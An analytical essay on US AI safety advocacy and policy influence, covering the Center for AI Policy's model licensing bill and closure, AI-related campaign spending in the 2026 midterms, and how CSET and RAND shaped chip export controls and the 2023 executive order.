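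These rules make research the easiest work for a foundation to fund. A donor in the top tax bracket can also recover roughly a third of a gift to a charity, but nothing from a gift to an advocacy group. Foundations, corporate matching schemes and the charitable accounts that many rich people use often cannot give to a 501(c)(4). A former CAIP staff member estimated that these restrictions closed off about 38 percent of American giving.

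But the law is only part of the explanation, and the funders who stayed out of lobbying had mostly chosen to. Open Philanthropy recommended a large contribution to ARI, and a billionaire can always donate after-tax money.

### The three groups

The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction two months before. The center's director is Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. The fund's best-known campaign was in California, where it co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to plan for catastrophic failures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

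In Washington, the Action Fund talks mainly about national security and has focused on chips. It wants ways to check where advanced chips are after they are sold and more capacity for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, both of which an official could support without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The group's name mentions neither safety nor risk, and it aimed to be the group that Washington policymakers consulted on any AI policy question. It works on harms AI already causes and on larger dangers, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon. By 2025 it had the largest team of any AI safety advocacy group, including its own researchers and a number of people with conventional policy careers.

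CAIP was the bluntest of the three. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wanted Congress to worry about biological weapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) and the gradual loss of human power to machines, and his staff said so in meetings. CAIP and the Action Fund both received support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

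CAIP started with four volunteers with no political experience, most of whom left soon after it made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe says he joined as legislative director and ended up also managing the staff and writing grant applications. The group averaged about six full-time workers and did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025, a few months before it ran out of money.

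### A bill to license advanced AI

CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. The bill would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to get the government's permission before releasing them. A year later CAIP revised it to appeal to Republicans, giving more of the work to private auditors and less to civil servants.

In the revised version, a developer would have to hire an outside auditor to examine a new model for catastrophic risks. A small federal office would then judge whether the audit is accurate and complete, and could block the model's release if it isn't satisfied. The office would have special powers to recruit technical staff quickly, at salaries closer to those in industry.

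Green-Lowe argued that this would fix a weakness of voluntary testing. A company that lets outsiders test its model can limit their access, rush them or give them a preliminary version with fewer abilities than the one it plans to sell. The testers have little bargaining power because the company can do without them. An auditor whose approval the company needs can insist on testing the version that will be sold. The federal office is still very important to the design because the company would presumably choose and pay its auditor, as companies do in accounting, where auditors have sometimes been too obliging.

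The bill also let victims of a catastrophe recover the full damages from any party that contributed to it, whether the model's developer, the maker of an add-on or a user. The developer therefore could not avoid liability by leaving the dangerous step to a small firm with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, but groups of private victims could sue only if their combined losses were at least $1 billion.

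Other parts would require the largest data centres to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and know who their customers were, and would require wholesalers to report when they sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. CAIP wanted the government to know enough about who had the chips to be able to impose a pause in AI development, though it did not ask for one.

Congress had produced nothing as complete. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had released a one-page framework in September 2023 but had not turned it into a bill when Green-Lowe wrote. Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a two-page proposal in April 2024 and a bill that December, but these dealt only with people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction, not with systems escaping their developers' control.

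CAIP did not expect its bill to pass soon. It also published an annual action plan of smaller requests, which in 2025 were whistleblower protections, better cybersecurity, and a requirement that developers plan for emergencies.

### What 406 meetings achieved

In a little under two years, CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, or about four a week. They also ran eight briefings in Congress on subjects such as AI in education, cybersecurity and the workforce, reaching over 150 staffers. Green-Lowe said a panel on AI and music was meant to meet aides who would never have come to one on catastrophe. In February 2025 CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, spent half an hour looking round. Wasil, working alone, had held 50 to 70 meetings in two months, so CAIP's total is less impressive than the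 number of its meetings that were repeat visits.

Green-Lowe wrote that he and his colleagues met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. Their 406 meetings average a little over 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, so he must have been counting only the offices most active on AI. He said that legislative directors and committee lawyers often called CAIP for advice. Those calls would be better evidence of CAIP's standing than the number of meetings because, as he acknowledged, a junior aide will meet with almost any group once or twice, since refusing would cause more trouble.

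CAIP's most concrete results were changes to three draft bills that congressional offices accepted, for example to give a safety office more powers, protect safety officials' funding, or assign a new power to an agency able to use it. None of the bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an exceptionally unproductive Congress, with some justification. Washington custom prevented him from naming the offices, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered or whether the bills had any chance of becoming law.

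CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe thought it absurd that no one else had endorsed it, because congressional offices take a lack of endorsements to mean that experts don't much care. He has a point, since many people in the field regarded engineered pandemics as a leading danger. Think tanks had written about the problem for years, but their publications didn't count as endorsements of the bill.

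As a 501(c)(4), CAIP could endorse candidates, and it endorsed two who had promised to work on AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments in language that resembled CAIP's questionnaire. In its last months, CAIP sent congressional offices 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, some at the offices' invitation.

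A former CAIP staff member, asked whether the group's work had made a difference, said they didn't really know. CAIP had been building relationships so that, in a future crisis, congressional staffers who needed a bill quickly would know whom to call. Muehlhauser recommended the same plan to individuals in 2021, and it has the same weakness for an organisation, which has to survive until the crisis comes.

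### Why it closed

In spring 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for money, warning that CAIP would otherwise close within 30 days. CAIP did not raise enough. Green-Lowe and the former colleague both blamed funders' preference for research, though the colleague, writing afterwards, gave more weight to CAIP's own faults.

The colleague thought the worst mistake was hiring too fast. Some people ended up in jobs that did not suit them, and the team lacked technical expertise. A reorganisation helped but still left some of them in unsuitable jobs. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders told the colleague that these problems, more than any dislike of advocacy, had put donors off.

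A funder could reasonably have turned CAIP down on those grounds. An AI group is useful to aides because it has technical expertise they lack, and a group with six staff can't absorb many bad hires. The founders' departure would also worry any donor. But none of the people the colleague consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good, and funders had supported research organisations that had problems too. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions while remaining sceptical of its research as a whole.

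The evidence for a general preference for research over advocacy is a set of rough counts. Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and his colleague thought the ratio was closer to five to one. The colleague also counted more than ten programmes that trained AI safety researchers and none that trained advocates. On the staff of the main funders, the colleague counted four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

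The colleague's best guess was that direct advocacy got about 2.5 percent of all spending on AI safety, or $20 million out of $800 million a year. The colleague was 90 percent sure that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent, or $8 million to $120 million. Many grants are private, and some funders had warned that they might not publish political ones.

These figures depend on who counts as an advocate. CSET is a research organisation, but its staff gave more than 300 briefings in 2023, many of them presumably to the kind of aide CAIP was trying to see. Horizon's fellows work in congressional offices. If those people count, the field was putting a good deal of effort into talking to Washington, though few of them were free to ask Congress to pass a particular law.

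### Whether the field needed more lobbying

Green-Lowe argues for lobbying Congress because only Congress can both overrule the largest companies and make rules that last. Presidents can cancel their predecessors' orders, as Trump did with Biden's on AI, and Congress can override state laws, but it seldom repeals laws it has passed. Its members also want to know who supports a bill before they put effort into it. In meetings, they often asked Green-Lowe's staff what other groups thought of a proposal, which they couldn't learn from a research paper.

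Failed research usually just wastes money, while lobbying can do damage, so a cautious funder with decades to spare should probably fund research first. The former colleague complained that many funders said they might have five years but behaved as if they had decades.

Over time, one group's outreach seems to make officials more willing to hear from others. Foster, for example, came to CAIP's demonstration and has since gone to other groups' AI safety events. Some people in the field feared that a bad group would instead use up officials' patience and keep a better one from getting in. That concern has some merit within a single week, when one group may take the half-hour another could have used.

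The more serious fear is that lobbying will produce a bad law or tie the cause to one party. Flynn warned in 2017 that Congress rarely reverses itself, a fact Green-Lowe gave as the reason for going to Congress. But a lasting law helps only if it is good, and by Muehlhauser's calculation even a modest chance of harm can double the cost of doing good. CAIP's former staff replied that a law can include an expiry date. They also said that critics who feared bad rules should identify the bad clauses in the model bill, which few seem to have done.

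They answered concerns about partisanship by arguing that AI was entering politics whatever the safety groups did. Later events tend to support this, since holding back from lobbying did not keep AI out of party politics. CAIP met with offices of both parties, rewrote its bill for Republicans, and closed in 2025. AI still became a partisan subject as data centres were built near people's homes and technology investors began funding election campaigns. It is less clear whether more lobbying would have produced a law, as Congress passed very few laws on anything in those years.

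### Campaign money

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies and individuals have been able to spend as much as they like on elections. They usually do so through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that doesn't name its own donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes how AI companies and executives copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat candidates who favoured regulating it.

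Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in expected funding. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The group wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Brockman later withdrew a second $25 million, partly because OpenAI's own staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

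Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and ARI's Carson founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Its central organisation is an advocacy group, Public First Action, with one PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

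*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the largest known donor to Public First Action, gave $40 million in all, on condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for lobbying and staff while other donors' money goes to campaigns. On the other side, Leading the Future's affiliated advocacy group, Build American AI, also doesn't have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out.

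Two more groups began opposing the industry in 2026. Guardrails Alliance receives money from AI workers and teachers' unions, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) places both in a separate camp of "AI populists", who object more to the people who control AI than to the technology. Most totals for "safety" money include both groups, although many of their concerns are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

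According to Gage, Federal Election Commission filings as of 6 November showed $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from industry groups. The groups that wanted more regulation had therefore supplied about 61 percent of the money.

Other counts differ from Gage's $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) put Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million by mid-October, already more than Gage's figure for the whole industry side three weeks later. The trackers evidently include different committees or kinds of spending, and their totals are reliable only to within several million dollars. All of these totals are far below the $180 million or more that Campaign Legal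 Center says AI developers, executives and investors had given to political groups by September. Some of the rest was still unspent, and some had gone to advocacy groups that report much less about how they use it.

Much of what the groups did spend went to a single primary. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. By either count, roughly a third of all the safety side's money went to supporting Bores, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, supports much the same AI policy. He also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

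### What the midterm results show

Gage reports that in November Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Its costliest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together set out to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Carson said that Public First had shown its might.

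Scores like these are easy to inflate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the crypto industry's main network did so by backing likely winners. The network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 of its races with safe or likely winners and only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The populists' total of 11 counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him, so they beat ten people.

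They also beat them in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the ten were Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) lists the biggest spenders of all kinds in the general election, and they form two groups. The main super PAC for Senate Democrats put 100 percent of its money behind winners, and its Republican counterpart put 3 percent. Both were professional organisations with hundreds of millions of dollars, and they differed in the party they supported.

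Public First's own results are the best evidence on this point, because it funded candidates of both parties who were open to regulating AI. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, on whose primary it spent $960,000 (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). If a candidate's position on AI had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better. The Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but that is only one race.

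In a poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report these results in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. They conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, though they had reason to claim credit. The clearest votes were on data centres, which lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, and blocking a data centre in one town does not make the next AI model safer.

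Political spending can matter without changing who wins. The crypto industry's real success after 2024 was that members of Congress feared it, and donors on the safety side told Curi they mainly wanted to stop the AI industry from silencing candidates in the same way. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, gave to both parties for that reason. Leading the Future did badly at creating that fear. In its last weeks it spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so it was evidently still willing to help a candidate who had opposed the industry's wishes.

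Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also doubts that AI decided most votes, but expects the new Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That is close to what CAIP was asking for when it closed. The bill would still need President Trump's signature and some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

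## Evidence of influence on federal policy

An adviser influences a policy only if the government does something it would not have done without her. Counts of briefings and election victories don't measure this, because officials may already have intended to do what she wanted. Nobody can observe what they would otherwise have decided, so researchers look for indirect signs.

Advice can only have influenced a decision if it came first, but timing alone proves little, since think tanks often write about whatever officials are already considering. Matching text is better evidence if it includes a detail, such as an unusual number, that two people would be unlikely to choose separately. It also helps to find someone who carried the idea into government, such as an author who took a job there and worked on the same policy. The researcher then has to consider other explanations, including other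 people who wanted the policy and events that would have pushed the government to act anyway.

The Nunn-Lugar Act came unusually close to a fair test of whether expert advice changed policy, because a similar measure had failed only weeks before Ash Carter briefed the senators. No federal AI policy allows such a clear before-and-after comparison.

### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, reported that technology experts thought these were the broadest export controls in a decade. The controls are the strongest evidence that CSET changed federal policy.

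CSET's researchers had worked on the subject for more than two years. In April 2020 Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, published a paper with Brookings on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) turned the idea into a detailed plan. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies to build its own chip industry, but its factories relied on "chokepoints", inputs that only the United States and its allies could supply. The most important were lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Without them China would have to keep importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply its army or its surveillance agencies.

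The government adopted some of this plan and went well beyond the rest.

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The government's policy, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presume that licences for advanced Chinese factories will be denied | Much the same |
| Allies | Agree on controls with the other producing countries | Act alone and keep negotiating; Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 |
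| AI chips | Block dangerous users and uses, but allow ordinary commercial sales | Presume denial for the whole country above a performance threshold |
| Chips made abroad with American technology | Use American law to block them only in cases of major risk | Use it to block advanced AI chips for China |

The details of the equipment rules are close to Khan's. He had compared four possible cut-offs, measured in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. A cut-off at 45 nanometres would have covered $9.6 billion of China's projected equipment purchases in 2021, and one at 16 nanometres only $1.1 billion. He expected the 16-nanometre cut-off to cost equipment makers little and to work well in the medium or long term. The government set its cut-off for processors at 16 or 14 nanometres. However, manufacturers switch to a different transistor structure at about that size, so the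 government might have chosen the same cut-off without Khan's work.

The reasoning also matches, in a smaller way. Khan had argued that the United States would attract Dutch and Japanese cooperation by putting "skin in the game", meaning restricting its own companies' equipment. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, used the same phrase to explain why the United States had gone first. The phrase is common, but Estevez was also making the same argument.

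Khan had warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, which relied on Chinese customers. The government chose them anyway because narrow controls seemed not to work. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, American companies had obeyed the ban on sales to the Chinese military, but resellers inside China had still supplied the military. The most dramatic part of the policy therefore did not come from CSET's best-known report on the subject, though Khan was in government by then and may have changed his mind.

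The evidence of influence through people is stronger. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Khan, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration by 2021, and all four had worked at CSET or written for it. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI, had also joined by then. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate.

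Federal records show that Matheny, by then at the White House, brought in Buchanan under the law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it every month. The article acknowledged that his and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors had dictated their views.

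But they did not have to persuade the new administration to take an interest. Officials had told them to start work on equipment controls during the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them. This fits two explanations equally well. CSET's reports may have put equipment controls on the agenda, or Biden's advisers may have wanted to slow China down and hired the people who had already worked out how to do it.

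The first Trump administration had also left precedents. In 2019 it restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but suppliers avoided the rule by shipping goods that had never been in the United States. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the best lithography machines. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra traces the competition to Trump's measures against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

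Other people were working on the same idea. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) reviewed export controls on chipmaking equipment three months before Khan's report came out. CNAS recommended stronger equipment controls with allies, although it too had received money from Open Philanthropy. Thomas Krueger had handled export controls at the National Security Council since 2020, and his Just Security biography credits him with helping to form policy on AI and semiconductor exports. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) called Sullivan an architect of the rules.

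Biden would probably have imposed some controls without CSET, since both parties wanted to be tough on China and the legal tools already existed. It is less likely that they would have come as early or been as well designed. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk called Biden's rules technologically literate, in contrast to Trump's erratic late measures, such as blacklisting the phone maker Xiaomi. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the national-security commission had been the two most influential outside bodies. His opinion is more credible because CSIS competes with CSET for attention. But CSET and the commission were not independent, since Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET.

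The controls may also have affected policy towards Russia. According to two people who spoke to The Wire China, the government was preparing a rule on foreign-made goods for China when Sullivan asked, at a Christmas party in 2021, why it should not use the rule against Russia too. The government did so after Russia invaded Ukraine the following February.

It is unclear whether the controls lowered the risk of catastrophe. Khan had proposed using the supply of AI chips against anyone who developed AI so recklessly that competitors would be tempted to cut corners too. Weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan said the goal was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China, but some in the field feared a race for the lead. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser described the field's lack of agreed goals and listed CSET's semiconductor reports among the most informative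 research he had read.

The controls grew stricter until January 2025 and have since become negotiable. In August 2025 the Trump administration reversed a ban on selling one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips, the H20, to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It had already closed the National Security Council office that helped design the controls, and the Commerce bureau that runs them had lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would amount to cancelling the policy.

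### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that contained 150 requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*. The most important one for catastrophic risk applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer had to tell the government about the model's training, its protection against theft, and its results in safety tests. Ten thousand advanced chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need more than nine months to reach that total.

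Six weeks earlier Jeff Alstott of RAND had suggested the same number to a Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed that the government require owners of very large computing clusters to report them, make developers guard their most powerful models against theft, and have independent assessors check those models before release. He also proposed that developers be able to share safety problems without legal risk, and that companies that make synthetic DNA know their customers and screen their orders.

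The main public account of RAND's part in the order is a Politico article from December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, summarised it in a letter to Matheny at RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped with it. Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson said only that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions.

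Written drafts are better evidence than anything in the chip case, even if the two sides disagree about how much RAND wrote. The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alstott may have taken it from a draft of the order if RAND was already working with the White House in September. It was also a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round figure just above the largest existing models. Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet made.

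Cruz said the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals. He had a motive to exaggerate RAND's role, since he was accusing it of helping the administration censor Americans. The order was weaker than Alstott's testimony in several places. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back a model that failed an independent assessment, while the order required companies to report the results of their own tests. He wanted a general duty to screen DNA orders, but the order relied mainly on conditions attached to federal research money. The order's threshold for reporting a computing cluster was equivalent to 25,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the 10,000 chips he had suggested.

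These differences suggest that officials used RAND's advice selectively. They knew the people giving it, since Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House, where Buchanan was now the president's special adviser on AI. They also had their own policy, under which seven AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to have their models tested by outsiders and to share information about the risks. Even without RAND, an order on AI would probably have included some form of reporting. RAND more likely contributed the rule's wording and its emphasis on theft and biological weapons.

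Alstott's other major effort that year, the licensing plan he had shown to congressional staffers, never became law. He had more success with the White House, where a few officials who already trusted him could act without a vote.

An executive order is also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. The number 10^26 appeared again in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, and in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, but by then anyone could have copied it from the order.

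### The AI Safety Institute

Two days after the order, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to work out how to test advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

CSET recommended a national AI testing facility at NIST before the government set up a similar body there, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Muehlhauser also counts the government safety institutes among the field's achievements. Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, is the clearest example of someone who brought the field's ideas into government. The Commerce Department named him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

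NIST was an obvious place to put such a body even without CSET's advice. Congress had told it in a 2020 law to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and it had published one in January 2023. The immediate prompt was probably Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's announcement of a British safety institute the week before. If so, part of the field's influence on Washington came through Britain, where people concerned about long-term risks were also prominent in AI policy, according to Politico.

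In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would still sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and look for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also examine Chinese and other foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

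The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept much of the testing. Trump's appointees would have had little reason to keep an institute that existed only to please people worried about extinction, so they evidently found it useful for their own purposes. That makes it harder to credit the institute's survival to the people who first argued for it.

In May 2026, newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order requiring the government to test and approve AI models before release, according to the advocacy group Encode AI. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to approving a new drug. At the time, officials were meeting technology companies about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that could threaten cybersecurity. The order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

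Mythos explains the timing of that order better than seven years of policy research does. An administration that had come to office promising fewer rules changed its position when it saw a model that could do serious damage. Earlier work probably had a more limited effect, in that by 2026 the government already had an office that knew how to test models and had agreements with some of the companies, so it did not have to create one in a hurry. It is unclear how long that would have taken, but staff with the right skills are hard to hire quickly.

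### Experiments on legislators

A controlled experiment can rule out rival explanations by choosing at random who gets the advice. The best-known one on AI policy involved American state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 of them, inviting them to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

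Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email. Each legislator got a story, neutral expert information with a fact sheet, or basic background on the think tank, which served as the control. Each came in two forms, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and society. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

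*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised state legislators' engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories worked better. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. Legislators responded more in states with larger and better-paid legislatures, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

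These are relative increases, so the absolute differences may be small. If 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, a 34 percent increase would bring the total to 67. The experiment also measured only attention. A click doesn't show that the legislator agreed with anything, and in many offices an aide may have clicked. Schiff and Schiff did not track how the legislators voted.

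The emails also did not test a warning about catastrophe. They went out a year before ChatGPT, when few state legislators had reason to hold strong views on AI. Members of Congress also have more staff than state legislators and hear from far more lobbyists. The lack of a party difference may also have been temporary. Schiff later surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which studies how partisanship takes hold in AI policy.

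The result counts against one belief behind the move to Washington, that technical expertise is what gets policymakers' attention. It also suggests that advisers did not need to talk about China to get that attention, at least at the state level.

Experiments on other subjects have come closer to measuring decisions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four at random, so he could compare support for a bill between legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not. The briefings affected support. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts* (Lee 2021) reports a survey in which state and local officials of both parties moved towards the experts' evidence when they saw it.

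These findings make it more plausible that briefings on AI can change minds. But experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so an official who wants to follow the evidence may not know whom to believe. A Washington think tank could run a test like Zelizer's on its own work. It cannot brief every office in the same month, so it could randomly choose which offices to brief first, then check whether their members were more likely to co-sponsor the relevant bills than members whose offices had not yet been briefed.

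### Bills and voluntary promises in late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department evaluate the most powerful systems. The AI Kill Switch Act and Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence are also pending. Any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

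Different parts of the field had some influence on the bills. Government evaluation of frontier models is close to what Alstott and Matheny recommended in 2023, and Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow at the time. Sanders's ban goes far beyond anything CSET or RAND proposed and is much closer to what MIRI and ControlAI demand. He introduced it within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which is a more obvious cause than any briefing.

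The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

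Outside auditors were also central to the Center for AI Policy's revised model bill, and the center had won a few edits to other bills before it closed in 2025. But governments have long used private auditors in finance, so the White House could easily have found the idea elsewhere. The accord also lacks the federal office that gave the bill's auditors their power by being able to block a model's release. In the summer before the accord, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests, and in the month before it, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Under that pressure, an administration that disliked regulation would probably have asked the companies for promises even if no one had spent the previous seven years preparing proposals.

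## Funders, party politics and trust in the advice

RAND's drafts were useful to the White House only if officials could trust the people who wrote them. Some critics say the think tanks depended on a funder with ties to the leading AI companies. Others say that warnings about distant disasters drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, or that the whole effort served the Democratic Party.

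### Dependence on one funder

When Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for almost all of CSET's work. It had given RAND more than $15 million that spring and had made several grants to CNAS, including one in 2020 specifically for Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI.

The funder's leaders had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that a licensing law would cover. Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy pledged OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board. According to Open Philanthropy, he recommended the AI gift to RAND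 in April 2023. That September, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board.

The research organizations and their funders denied that the money affected the advice. RAND said its guidelines kept funders from influencing its conclusions, and that Matheny had no financial stake in Anthropic. CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

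These replies answer a charge of pressure or greed, but a funder seldom needs to pressure anyone, because it can choose people who already agree with it. Scharre may have come to favour licensing without any encouragement, but the grant still helped someone with that view work on AI, while a researcher who thought the danger imaginary had to find money elsewhere. Officials could therefore hear far more from one side even if every think tank were telling the truth about its independence.

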